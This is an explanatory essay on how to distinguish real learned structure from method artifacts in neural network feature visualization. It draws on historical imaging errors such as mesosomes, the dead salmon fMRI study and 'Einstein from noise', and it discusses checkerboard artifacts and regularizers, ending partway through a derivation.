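# Telling real structure from method artifacts in neural network feature visualization

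## What a feature visualization is and what counts as an artifact

Feature visualization is a method for studying an artificial neural network by making pictures of what its parts respond to. A program usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels little by little until one chosen part of the network responds strongly. The finished picture may show fur, feathers or something like a face. This structure sometimes reflects what that part has learned, but it can also come from the program, the rules that keep the picture smooth, or a person's choice of which picture to put in a figure. Scientists call structure from these other sources an artifact. It looks no different on the page from learned structure, and people naturally read both as what the part has learned.

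### Networks, units and activations

An image network takes in an image as a grid of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and computes an answer from them, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. It does this in layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. It adjusts them, often over a million or more labelled images, until the answers are mostly right. People have to find out afterwards what the layers in between compute. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a Google blog post, describes networks of 10 to 30 layers in which the first may respond to edges, middle ones to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to entire buildings or trees.

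The unit under study is either a single neuron, which covers one position in the image, or a channel, which is one filter applied across the whole image. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examined a network nearly identical to AlexNet, a widely used design with 60 million trained weights. The network's fifth layer has 256 channels, and each gives a 13 × 13 grid of activations. Channel 151 had high activations for human, cat and lion faces, although the training images had no category for faces.

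Neuroscientists had worked this way long before. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes how, in the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from a cell in its visual cortex. They found that the cell fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. The bar was the cell's preferred stimulus. Feature visualization builds a preferred stimulus for a unit instead of trying images one by one.

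### Activation maximization

The standard procedure, activation maximization, runs as follows.

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Feed it to the network and read off the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. For every pixel, this gives how fast the activation would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter.
4. Change every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
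5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation no longer rises or the planned number of steps runs out.

In symbols, each step replaces the image x with x + η ∂f(x)/∂x, where f(x) is the activation and η is the step size. Training uses the same kind of calculation but changes the weights, which stay fixed here. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 steps for most of its pictures, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000.

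On its own this rarely gives anything a person can interpret. Nguyen and colleagues show a result for the "bell pepper" output of a classifier: the network labels the image a bell pepper, and a person sees coloured static. So nearly everyone adds a second demand, that the image should also look reasonable:

x* = argmax f(x) − λR(x)

Here x ranges over all possible images and f(x) is again the activation. R(x) is the regularizer, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less smooth or less natural by some chosen measure, and λ sets the penalty's weight. "Argmax" means the x that makes the whole expression largest, and x* is that image, the finished picture. In practice the search climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, a 2013 paper by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, used the sum of the squared pixel values as R(x), and *Zero-Shot Textual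 Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still states the problem in the same general form. Instead of adding a penalty term, many researchers regularize by changing the image between steps, for example by blurring or shifting it slightly.

The function f can be the activation of one neuron, the average over a channel, the score for a class, or a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of many units. A researcher chooses R, which usually contains no information about the unit under study. The picture is therefore a compromise between what f measures in the network and the researcher's view of what images should look like.

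### Saliency maps and dataset examples

Two other kinds of picture often appear beside feature visualizations, and they answer different questions.

A saliency map marks which parts of one input mattered for the network's output. Simonyan and colleagues presented this method in the same paper as their class pictures. Both use the gradient of the class score, but a saliency map leaves the photograph unchanged. They computed the gradient once, took its size at each pixel (the largest of the three colour values), and displayed the result as a map, which applies only to that photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) contrast such maps with feature visualization, which attempts to explain a unit's general sensitivity. Researchers sometimes use both on one network. For example, *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using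 explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) pairs synthetic images for a network's filters with maps of the regions that mattered in randomly selected training images.

Dataset examples are real images that strongly activate a unit, commonly the top nine in a large collection. They have the advantage of containing nothing synthetic, but they are ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. Nine images may also be too few to show everything a unit responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose top nine images all show dogs' faces, but which also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of the webcam. The optimized pictures partly showed this.

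Olah and colleagues argue that optimization separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the causes. This is true in that the gradient doesn't push the image toward including a branch that has no effect on the activation. But it does push the image toward anything that raises the activation, including patterns that no photograph contains.

### From 2009 to present use

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximization on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They kept the overall magnitude of the image constant by rescaling it after each step, and used no penalty term. To their surprise, nine random starts gave roughly the same pattern for most units. They kept the result with the highest activation.

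Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to a large classifier in 2013. Researchers then spent several years developing ways to regularize the search, including blurring, random shifts and, in 2016, learned priors, which use an image generator to limit the search to images it can produce. In 2017, Olah and colleagues gathered these techniques in an article in the online journal *Distill*, added their own and applied them to every channel of GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier. They remark that most notable papers on feature visualization present an approach to regularization as one of their main points. Much of the improvement in how these pictures look therefore came from better choices of the regularizer R, so a more attractive picture is not necessarily a more accurate one.

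Researchers in 2025 and 2026 use feature visualization widely, often on something other than single neurons. Many now apply it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. *SALVE* (2025) does this for image classifiers, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) does it for the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualizes directions that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse". *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applies the method to a model that predicts human brain activity. On newer networks, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) still finds repetitive patterns and irrelevant features in the output of current methods. Because of such artifacts, *A Distributional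 View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) samples many natural-looking images instead of searching for a single best one.

### What counts as an artifact

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (1999) defines an artifact in experimental science as a result that comes from the experimental arrangement and not from the natural phenomenon under study. WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result* summarizes a two-part definition by the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen. The first part is that some deviant process enters the causal chain between the thing and the observation of it. The second part depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, kidney stones make sparkles on a sonogram, which are artifacts to an anatomist because nothing in a kidney sparkles, but a sign of the stones to a doctor.

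What counts as an artifact depends on what the viewer wants to know. Coloured static that excites the "bell pepper" output is an artifact to someone studying how the network recognizes peppers in photographs, but a result to someone studying how to fool networks. Zhu and Cangelosi, for example, use activation maximization to make images that fool networks. For someone who wants to understand a unit, an artifact is structure in the picture that comes from the method or the selection of images, rather than from what the network learned or does with ordinary inputs.

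That definition contains two questions that people often run together:

- Does the picture depend on what the network learned?
- Does it show what drives the unit on ordinary inputs?

If a feature visualization looks much the same after someone scrambles the network's weights, it doesn't show what the network learned. A visualization that passes this test can still mislead about how a unit responds to ordinary inputs. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately built a network in which one unit responds to feathers in photographs but its visualization shows a donut. The donut reflects something the network learned, because another unit had learned to respond to donuts, but it doesn't show how the feather unit responds to photographs. Because the network was rigged, the example proves only that such a mismatch is possible, not how often it occurs.

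The distinction is usually less clear in networks that nobody has manipulated. Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimized an image for one raw channel of their generator and got a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. The dataset examples for that channel were all animals, so the image clearly reflects something the network learned. But it drove the channel's activation to 14.3, above the normal range of 3 to 5, and they concluded that the optimizer had found a peak that ordinary images do not reach. A high activation alone does not show that an image is an artifact, however. Their image for one sparse-autoencoder feature showed diagonal strokes and reached 10.6, against a usual maximum of 3 to 4, and they judged that the images that normally activate the feature also share a diagonal composition.

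In the best-known success of the method, Mordvintsev and colleagues optimized images for a network's dumbbell class and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Neither noise nor smoothing produces an arm, so the network had very probably learned to associate arms with dumbbells. Their blog post does not report measuring whether an arm in a photograph raises the dumbbell score, so the result is only partly tested.

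### Three places where an artifact can enter

Many networks contain layers that shrink the image grid by skipping positions or merging neighbours. Olah and colleagues show that each such layer puts a checkerboard pattern into the gradient, which carries it into the picture. The network's architecture causes this pattern regardless of what the weights have learned. The picture also depends on how the optimizer represents the image. When they adjusted the image's frequencies instead of its pixels, with the same objective, they got quite different pictures.

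**The regularizer or prior.** *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes pictures made with a penalty on bright pixels to promote dark backgrounds, so a dark background in one of them is not evidence about the network. Artifacts from a learned prior are harder to spot, because an image generator can supply whole objects. Olah and colleagues, and later Görgün and colleagues, warn that it becomes unclear what came from the network and what came from the generator. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found a related problem in their starting images, which they made by amplifying a channel inside the generator. One image contained a house-like shape, which they discarded as an artifact because it also appeared for unrelated channels under the same random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise).

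**The human choice of which picture to show.** A method may produce hundreds of pictures, of which a paper prints six. Olah and colleagues say they hand-picked some of theirs, the ones for random directions in activation space, for being interpretable. Those pictures show that interpretable directions exist, but not how common they are. Researchers can also affect which pictures readers see through their choice of settings. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned theirs by eye, narrowed the later tuning to channels with promising starting images, and for one setting ran both versions and reported the better of the two for each feature. As they strengthened the regularization, one feature changed from a muddy, crowd-like texture to a clean cable. That feature's dataset examples also contain cables, which the researchers take as a sign that the stronger settings helped the optimizer find something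 real. They may well be right, but someone who picks settings by looking at the pictures can favour the expected answer without meaning to, so the match is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the settings beforehand.

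## What past imaging errors teach about checking a picture

Biologists were arguing about artifacts in images long before anyone visualized neural networks. They accepted some structures that their own chemicals had created and dismissed others that were really in the cell, and some of these mistakes lasted for decades. Historians and philosophers have since studied what changed the biologists' minds, so these cases are a good guide to which checks catch errors.

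### Mesosomes

In the 1950s electron microscopists began to see bag-shaped folds of membrane inside bacteria, which researchers came to call mesosomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012) dates the belief in them from about 1960 to 1983. Biologists thought mesosomes were working parts of the cell, a little like the nucleus or mitochondria of higher organisms, and suggested that they helped bacteria divide, respire or form spores.

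Nobody could check this with a light microscope, because bacteria are too small. An electron microscope shows finer detail but works in a vacuum, so wet cells need extensive preparation. Microscopists usually soaked the cells in a fixative, a chemical such as osmium tetroxide that holds structures in place, then embedded them in resin and cut them into extremely thin slices. The other main technique was to freeze the cells quickly and break them open along their membranes. Mesosomes appeared with both techniques, and Nanne Nanninga and Charles Remsen each described them in frozen *Bacillus subtilis* in a 1968 paper. Laboratories saw them repeatedly, hence the title of Allchin's *The Very Reproducible (But Illusory) Mesosome* (2022).

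In the 1970s several groups compared fixed cells with unfixed ones and found that the number of mesosomes depended on how they had treated the cells beforehand. Other experiments showed that the fixatives damage membranes directly. Cells frozen rapidly without a chemical fixative had no mesosomes. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), Dubochet, McDowell and colleagues examined thin sections of bacteria still frozen in their own water, with no fixative, stain or drying. Cutting frozen material damages it badly, but the damage always lines up with the direction of the cut, so they could recognize and discount it. By the mid-1980s microbiologists had concluded that mesosomes were an artifact.

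Repeating the observation didn't expose the error, because most repetitions used the fixative and so caused the same damage. Exposing it took a comparison that varied the fixative.

### Real structures mistaken for artifacts

The Golgi apparatus had the opposite history. Camillo Golgi described it in 1898 as a fine network inside nerve cells that he had stained with silver. Other researchers' stains gave different shapes, and living cells usually showed nothing in the same place, so many biologists suspected that the stain had created it. In 1949 George Palade and Albert Claude argued that the apparatus consisted of myelin figures, onion-like layers that fats can form during preparation. The argument was still going in 1951, when R. R. Bensley published *Facts versus Artifacts in Cytology: The Golgi Apparatus*.

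Within a few years, electron microscopists had found stacks of flattened membrane sacs where the silver stain had shown a network, in cells never treated with silver. This was strong evidence that silver had not created the structure, but weaker evidence against a fixation artifact, because the cells were still treated with a fixative. In the 1960s, Palade and James Jamieson gave gland cells radioactive amino acids and followed the newly made proteins through the Golgi apparatus on their way out of the cell. This was further evidence that the structure was real, since there was no reason to expect a staining artifact to lie on that route.

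Palade had met the same problem with his own discovery. In 1955 he described small particles in the cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus. Fixatives can make dissolved material clump together, so the particles might have been clumps. But Palade found them with two different fixatives. They were also especially common in embryonic, fast-growing and gland cells, which a general clumping effect would not obviously explain. The particles are now called ribosomes, and they make the cell's proteins. The two fixatives alone would have been weak evidence, because both are chemicals that act on the cell in related ways. Biologists now accept that ribosomes are real mainly because of what they do. In 1961, for example, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added an artificial RNA to a cell extract that still contained the protein-making machinery, and got a protein made of only one kind of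 amino acid.

Habitual suspicion of artifacts can lead researchers to dismiss real structure. In Davis's *Microscopic Artifacts In The History Of Biology*, a collection of microscopists' anecdotes, Tina Carvalho describes dismissing layered membranes she saw in copepods, small crustaceans, for years. She knew that myelin figures were a common artifact and that, according to the textbooks, invertebrates have no myelin, the wrapping that speeds up signals along nerve fibres. An undergraduate called April kept asking what it would mean if the membranes were real, and pointed out that each set had a nerve fibre in the middle. They also always appeared in the same nerve. Very rapid freezing, the technique that had made mesosomes disappear, showed orderly wrappings of membrane around the fibres. Myelin also explained ten years of puzzling data on how some species escape from danger.

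Davis also gives a medical example. Since the late nineteenth century, microscopists had seen curved bacteria in the stomach and dismissed them as artifacts or contamination. The pathologist Robin Warren noticed more of them where the inflammation was worse. Contamination after death wouldn't follow the disease so closely. The bacteria turned out to be a cause of stomach ulcers.

### The dead salmon

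Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) infers brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the head into small blocks called voxels, and software tests each voxel separately for a change in signal during a task. Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon for *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, work they first presented on a poster in 2009. They showed the salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations, asked it what emotion each person was feeling, and analysed the scan much as they would have analysed a human one.

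The software found an 81-cubic-millimetre cluster of "active" voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. The threshold was p < 0.001, meaning that a voxel containing only noise would pass less than once in a thousand tests. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 of them should pass by chance. Researchers often try to exclude these false positives by accepting only groups of neighbouring voxels. This gives limited protection because the software smooths the data first, which makes neighbours resemble each other. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which a threshold of p < 0.005 and a minimum cluster of ten voxels almost always produced "active" clusters from random noise.

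They then reran the analysis with two standard corrections. One limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of any false positive in the scan, and the other limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. The salmon had no active voxels with either limit set at 5%, or even at 25%. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/130,000, or about 0.0000004 per voxel. Many researchers think this is too strict for fMRI because neighbouring voxels are not independent tests.

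Every major analysis package already included these corrections, but in the five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked for 2008, only 60% to 75% of the relevant studies had used one. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 had. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, which honors research that makes people laugh, then think. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections, and critics of AI interpretability research have since borrowed the example.

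Statistical correction still leaves selection bias. If researchers pick the voxels that correlate best with some measurement and then report the correlation in those voxels, the figure will be too high, because the selection favoured voxels where noise happened to raise the correlation. Choosing which feature visualizations to print carries the same risk, and there is usually no number to correct.

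### Einstein from noise

Researchers use cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) to work out a molecule's shape from many thousands of extremely noisy pictures of its copies, frozen at unknown positions and angles. They line up the pictures and average them to cancel the noise. They often do the alignment with a template, an image of roughly what they expect to see.

This can go wrong in a spectacular way. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the structural biologist Helen Saibil, reproduces a recognizable portrait of Einstein made from 1,000 images of pure noise. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, set out the procedure and prove why it works:

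1. Take a photograph x as the template, and M images n₁, n₂, …, n_M that contain only noise.
2. For each noise image nᵢ, shift the template to every possible position s and compute the correlation ⟨nᵢ, x_s⟩, the sum of the products of matching pixels.
3. Find the shift that gives the highest correlation, and move the noise image back by that amount so that it lines up with the original template.
4. Average the M aligned images to get x̂.

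Without steps 2 and 3 the average would fade to a uniform grey. With them, the correlation between the average and the template is

⟨x̂, x⟩ = (1/M) Σᵢ max_s ⟨nᵢ, x_s⟩

At any one shift, the template's correlation with noise is zero on average. But the procedure keeps only the largest of thousands of these correlations, which is nearly always positive. Each image therefore contributes a small amount of the template, and these amounts add up while everything else cancels.

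A rough calculation shows how quickly averaging aligned noise images reproduces the template. Suppose a picture has 100 × 100 pixels, the template is scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at every pixel. If the correlations between the template and a noise image at the 10,000 possible shifts were independent, the largest would be about 3.9. The overall size of one noise image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixels) is about 100, so the template is invisible in it. Averaging 1,000 aligned images leaves the template part at 3.9 and shrinks the rest to about 3, so the template is now larger than the remaining noise. The effect is weaker for a real photograph, because its shifted copies resemble one another. This fits a finding by Balanov and colleagues that the average resembles the template more closely when the template's shifted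 copies are less alike.

Their main result explains why the face is so recognizable. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, and the phase sets where the wave's peaks fall. The phases of the average converge to those of the template, with squared error falling in proportion to 1/M, though the strengths need not converge. Edges and outlines depend mainly on the phases, so a viewer sees Einstein even though the picture isn't an exact copy. For other kinds of noise, the phases may not converge, but the average still correlates with the template. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) extends the analysis beyond simple shifts to a more general class of alignment problems.

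Unusually, more data makes this error worse, because each added image makes the false face clearer. The error can therefore easily mislead anyone who treats a sharp picture as a sign of success.

The issue became urgent in 2013, after a group published a three-dimensional structure of a molecule from HIV. Researchers debated in four follow-up papers whether the images contained the molecule or only noise, and Richard Henderson, a pioneer of cryo-EM, used the Einstein example to explain the danger. A template can also cause errors earlier, when software searches large micrographs for patches that might be molecules. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows that picking patches by their resemblance to a template reproduces the template even from pure noise.

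Cryo-EM researchers have developed controls to detect when an averaged image merely reproduces the template used to pick its patches. *Dual-target function validation of single-particle selection from low-contrast cryo-electron micrographs* (2013) reports a test on simulated micrographs of pure noise. Averaging the patches picked from them produced a copy of the template, which faded away when the patches were realigned with a second method that scored matches differently. Repeating the test on pictures of real ice gave the same result. The second test is the better control because real ice might have contained patterns that the simulated noise lacked.

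Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, describe another check, which is to replace the fine detail in the images with noise, rerun the whole analysis, and see how much fine detail comes back. Any that does must come from the analysis. They also describe the accepted practice of dividing the data in half and processing the halves separately. The separation has to be complete. If two halves of a set of pure noise images are processed with the same photograph of Einstein as the starting reference, both will produce Einstein, and the results will agree closely even though the data contain only noise.

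### What philosophers made of the mesosome

The philosopher of science Ian Hacking gave the best-known argument for trusting a microscope. Electron micrographs of blood platelets show small dark spots called dense bodies. A fluorescence microscope, which relies on quite different physics, shows spots in the same arrangement. As Nederbragt (2003) recounts in *Strategies to improve the reliability of a theory*, Hacking thought it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated physical processes produced identical patterns that were both artifacts. Philosophers call a result robust when independent methods agree on it.

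Nederbragt, a veterinary pathologist, accepts the argument but points out a gap in it. Agreement between the two methods rules out only the errors they do not share. Both microscopes imaged the same platelet samples, which someone had collected, stored and prepared. If one of those steps had created the spots, both microscopes would have shown them.

Mesosomes seemed to show that this gap matters in practice. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness had failed as a guide to what was real, because microscopists had used a variety of preparation techniques for 15 years and had taken the results as evidence for mesosomes. He also saw a circularity that the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress, in which scientists trust a technique because it gives the right result, and decide which result is right by using the technique. In *Defending Robustness*,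 Culp (1994) replied that a fuller reading of the research supports the opposite conclusion, because the more robust body of data eventually went against the mesosome and justified microscopists in rejecting it. In a later paper, *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, Culp answered Collins directly, arguing that agreement among several techniques can break this circularity if they depend on different theories.

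The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for Culp. For years some techniques showed mesosomes and others did not, so "more robust" must compare the evidence on each side, and nobody has found a way to measure this. The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Jacob Stegenga's objection that even when methods agree, it's hard to judge whether they are independent.

Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, doubts that microscopists reasoned from robustness at all. He argues that if they had, they would never have believed in mesosomes. His account conflicts with Rasmussen's account of the same years. Hudson thinks microscopists asked whether each preparation method preserved what was in the cell. At first they judged that chemical fixation did, but later experiments showed that it didn't. The philosopher Marcel Weber similarly thinks microscopists stopped believing in mesosomes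 because of an ordinary demonstration of cause and effect, which showed that the fixative caused the folds.

Hudson and Weber better explain what settled this case. Counting the techniques for and against would have given different answers in different years, whereas finding the cause explained both why mesosomes appeared and why they sometimes didn't. But the two approaches work together more easily than the dispute suggests. The frozen cells first gave microscopists a reason to suspect the fixative, and Nederbragt concludes that scientists used several strategies on the mesosome, with agreement between independent methods perhaps the decisive one. *Producing a Robust Body of Data with a Single Technique* takes the middle position that several arguments resting on separate assumptions can support one technique, which is useful when no second instrument exists.

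Hacking relied on intervention as well as agreement. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book, he argues that people learn to tell artifacts from real structure by doing things under the microscope, such as injecting fluid into one part of a cell and watching what happens. A practised microscopist can tell them apart with very little knowledge of optics.

### Five criteria for a trustworthy picture

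A check is useful only if it would probably have caught the error had there been one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of experiments on this idea. Repeating the standard preparation fails this requirement in the case of mesosomes, because the folds would have appeared whether or not living cells had them. The following five criteria are better checks, each for a different kind of error.

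1. **The structure survives changes of preparation that should not matter.** Ribosomes appeared with two fixatives, and mesosomes disappeared when microscopists left the fixative out. The change has to affect the step under suspicion. Nederbragt gives an example from an experiment to count bacteria that had invaded cultured cells from cows' udders. An antibiotic killed the bacteria outside the cells, and researchers counted the survivors. But some bacteria on the surface might have survived because the cells broke the antibiotic down. Trying a second antibiotic would do little to settle the matter.

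2. **The method shows nothing on a blank specimen.** The salmon and the noise images were blanks, and both gave positive results. A blank must go through every step that the real data went through, including the thresholds and the choice of what to show. If the researcher drops the selection step, the blank can't reveal what selection adds.

3. **An independent method with different weaknesses agrees.** The electron microscope found the Golgi apparatus without silver. Two halves of a cryo-EM dataset that start from the same template have the same weakness, so their agreement says little about whether the template is right.

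4. **The method recovers known specimens.** In the udder experiment, the researchers also tested a *Salmonella* strain known to invade cells and an *E. coli* strain known not to. Without the *Salmonella*, a count of zero could have meant that nothing had invaded or that the method couldn't detect invasion. This criterion is the necessary partner of the blank specimen, because a method that never shows anything passes every blank test.

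5. **The structure has consequences that people can predict and test.** If the Golgi apparatus handles proteins on their way out of the cell, radioactive proteins should pass through it, and they do. Predictions made in advance count for most. The copepod myelin explained data that researchers already had, which is good evidence, but it is easier to find an explanation for old data than to predict new data correctly.

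A picture can meet some of these criteria and fail others. For years mesosomes seemed to meet the third, because they appeared in frozen cells as well as fixed ones. Failures also differ in meaning. If a structure appears on a blank specimen, the picture is not evidence for it, but the structure may still exist in the real specimen, just as a living person has brain activity even if the software also reports some in a dead salmon.

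### Where networks differ from cells

Some of these checks are much easier on a neural network. A bacterium dies during preparation, and no two bacteria are alike, so microscopists could never compare the same cell with and without the fixative. A network is a file of numbers, so researchers can copy it, run it as often as they like, change one weight without changing the rest, and record every activation without disturbing anything. They can also scramble the weights to make the equivalent of a blank specimen. If they fix the random seed and the software settings, any difference between two pictures must come from the one thing they changed.

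Other checks are harder because there is often no agreed description of what a true feature in a network would be. Whether a bacterium contains a bag of membrane doesn't depend on the microscope, and everyone in the mesosome dispute knew roughly what it would mean for mesosomes to exist. But the channel that responded to human, cat and lion faces might detect faces, or it might equally detect some pattern that faces happen to share, or it might have no simple description. A researcher can know the exact value of every weight and still not know which of these a picture should show. This makes the fourth criterion especially difficult to apply, since known specimens are scarce and researchers mostly have to build them, as Geirhos and colleagues did with their feather unit.

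Hacking's coincidence argument is also weaker for feature visualization. It depended on many dense bodies appearing in the same arrangement under both microscopes. A micrograph records how a beam interacts with each part of a specimen, so positions in it correspond to positions in the cell. A feature visualization is an input to the network, and nothing inside the network has its layout. Two methods may both produce fur for the same unit, but the hairs will be in different places, and two images are much more likely to both look furry by accident than to have forty spots in the same positions. The methods are also less independent than light and electron microscopy. Most use the same activations and gradients, and the real images that researchers compare with the optimized ones often come from the network's training data.

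Of these cases, Einstein from noise is the closest parallel to feature visualization. Activation maximization, like template alignment, searches a huge number of possibilities and keeps the best, so it will return an image with a raised activation even when the network has learned nothing. A learned prior then makes the image resemble familiar objects, much as the template made the averaged noise resemble Einstein. The parallel isn't exact, because feature visualization doesn't average noise and the prior usually permits many different objects. But a face produced with a prior trained on faces needs a blank test at least as much as the portrait of Einstein did.

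## Vary the optimizer, the regularizer and the prior

Microscopists showed that the mesosome was an artifact by leaving out the fixative. Researchers can test a feature visualization in much the same way, by remaking it with a different optimizer, regularizer or prior and seeing which parts stay. Each of the three tends to leave its own kind of artifact, and knowing these artifacts first lets researchers change the suspected source instead of changing settings at random.

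### Noise and checkerboards

Without a regularizer, activation maximization usually produces noise. Olah and colleagues found that carefully tuning the step size did not prevent the noise, though a long enough run also brought out some of what the unit detects. Yosinski and colleagues describe such images as having extreme pixel values, fine repeating patterns, and copies of one motif with no overall layout.

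The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Both come from following the gradient to a pattern that strongly affects the network but means nothing to a person. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, note that networks trained to resist adversarial examples show less of this noise. So the noise depends partly on the network.

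In recent work, optimizing for a concept direction alone still often produces fine-grained artifacts like those in adversarial examples (*Probing the Probes*). When Szokalski and Modrzejewski started from random noise instead of a prepared image, the visualization of every channel and sparse-autoencoder feature they tested ended as noise, except in early layers. There, even a simple version of their method gave clear pictures, probably because the gradient has fewer layers to pass through.

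Part of the noise comes from the way networks shrink images. Take a single row of pixels, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and a filter that covers three pixels and moves two at a time (a width of 3 and a stride of 2). Its outputs are

y₀ = w₁x₀ + w₂x₁ + w₃x₂

y₁ = w₁x₂ + w₂x₃ + w₃x₄

y₂ = w₁x₄ + w₂x₅ + w₃x₆

Suppose the optimizer maximizes the sum of the outputs. Pixel x₂ affects both y₀ and y₁, so its gradient is w₁ + w₃. Pixel x₃ affects only y₁, so its gradient is w₂. If all three weights equal 1, the gradients along the row are 2, 1, 2, 1 (except at the edge), and every optimizer step adds these stripes to the image. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical factors multiply, so some pixels have four times the gradient of others nearby, which produces a checkerboard pattern.

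*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) studied the reverse operation, which image generators use to enlarge a small grid into a big one. Computing a gradient uses the same operation and so has the same problem. Training could in principle remove the pattern. With weights of 1, 2 and 1, for instance, every pixel in the row above would have a gradient of 2. But Odena and colleagues found that networks struggle to learn such a balance. Even when the width is a multiple of the stride, which makes the overlap uniform, networks often learn weights that cause similar patterns. The checkerboard also appeared in generators with random weights, before any training, which is good evidence that it comes from the architecture. Odena and colleagues attribute a second, less regular kind of fine noise to max pooling, a layer type that keeps only the largest of several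 neighbouring values.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause of the noise. In the first layer of a network they measured, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest edges averaged only 5.4. To use both, the next layer may need much larger weights on the fine filters. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would change fine detail in the image more than coarse detail. If they are right, some of the noise reflects learned weights, unlike the checkerboard, which can appear without any training.

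### Penalties and random transformations

A frequency penalty discourages fine detail directly. Total variation, for example, is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the program subtracts a multiple of it from the objective. Blurring the image between steps has a similar effect. Both suppress real edges as well as noise, so a blurry picture doesn't mean that the unit responds to blurry things. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found fine, feather-like textures in one channel's pictures, and every strength of total variation they tried smoothed them away.

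With transformation robustness, the program instead shifts, rotates or resizes the image at random before each step, so the search favours patterns that still activate the unit after small changes. It maximizes the average of f(τ(x)) over random transformations τ. For most of their pictures, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

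Shifting the image between steps reduces the checkerboard because it evens out the gradients. If the image moves by one pixel between two steps, gradients of 2, 1, 2, 1 in the first step become 1, 2, 1, 2 in the second, so each pixel receives a total of 3 over the two steps. Odena and colleagues show this with DeepDream, a technique that amplifies whatever a whole layer already responds to. The artifacts were severe when the image stayed in a fixed position and much weaker when its position changed at each step.

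*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) used shifts of up to 16 pixels for pictures of the later parts of a network, 4 pixels for some middle parts and none for the earliest parts studied, because large shifts made the final activation of the central neuron unreliable. This is sensible for getting accurate activations, but if the early and late pictures look different, the settings may be part of the reason. Bladon and Bent avoided this problem by using the same settings for all seven brain regions they compared.

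### Clouds from a random filter

A smoothness penalty can also create a pattern, and for a simple unit one can work out exactly which. With the image again written as a sum of waves, let X_k be the strength of wave k, and let |k| be its frequency, the number of cycles it makes across the image. Suppose the unit is linear, so that its activation is a weighted sum of these strengths, Σ W_k X_k. The weights W_k describe the unit completely. Now add a penalty that grows with frequency, which has nearly the same effect as penalizing squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The optimizer maximizes

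Σ W_k X_k − (λ/2) Σ |k|²|X_k|²

Setting the derivative for each wave to zero gives W_k − λ|k|²X_k = 0, and so

X_k = W_k / (λ|k|²)

(A full treatment uses complex numbers to keep track of the phases, and gives the same formula. The average brightness, at k = 0, has no penalty, so the researcher has to set it separately.)

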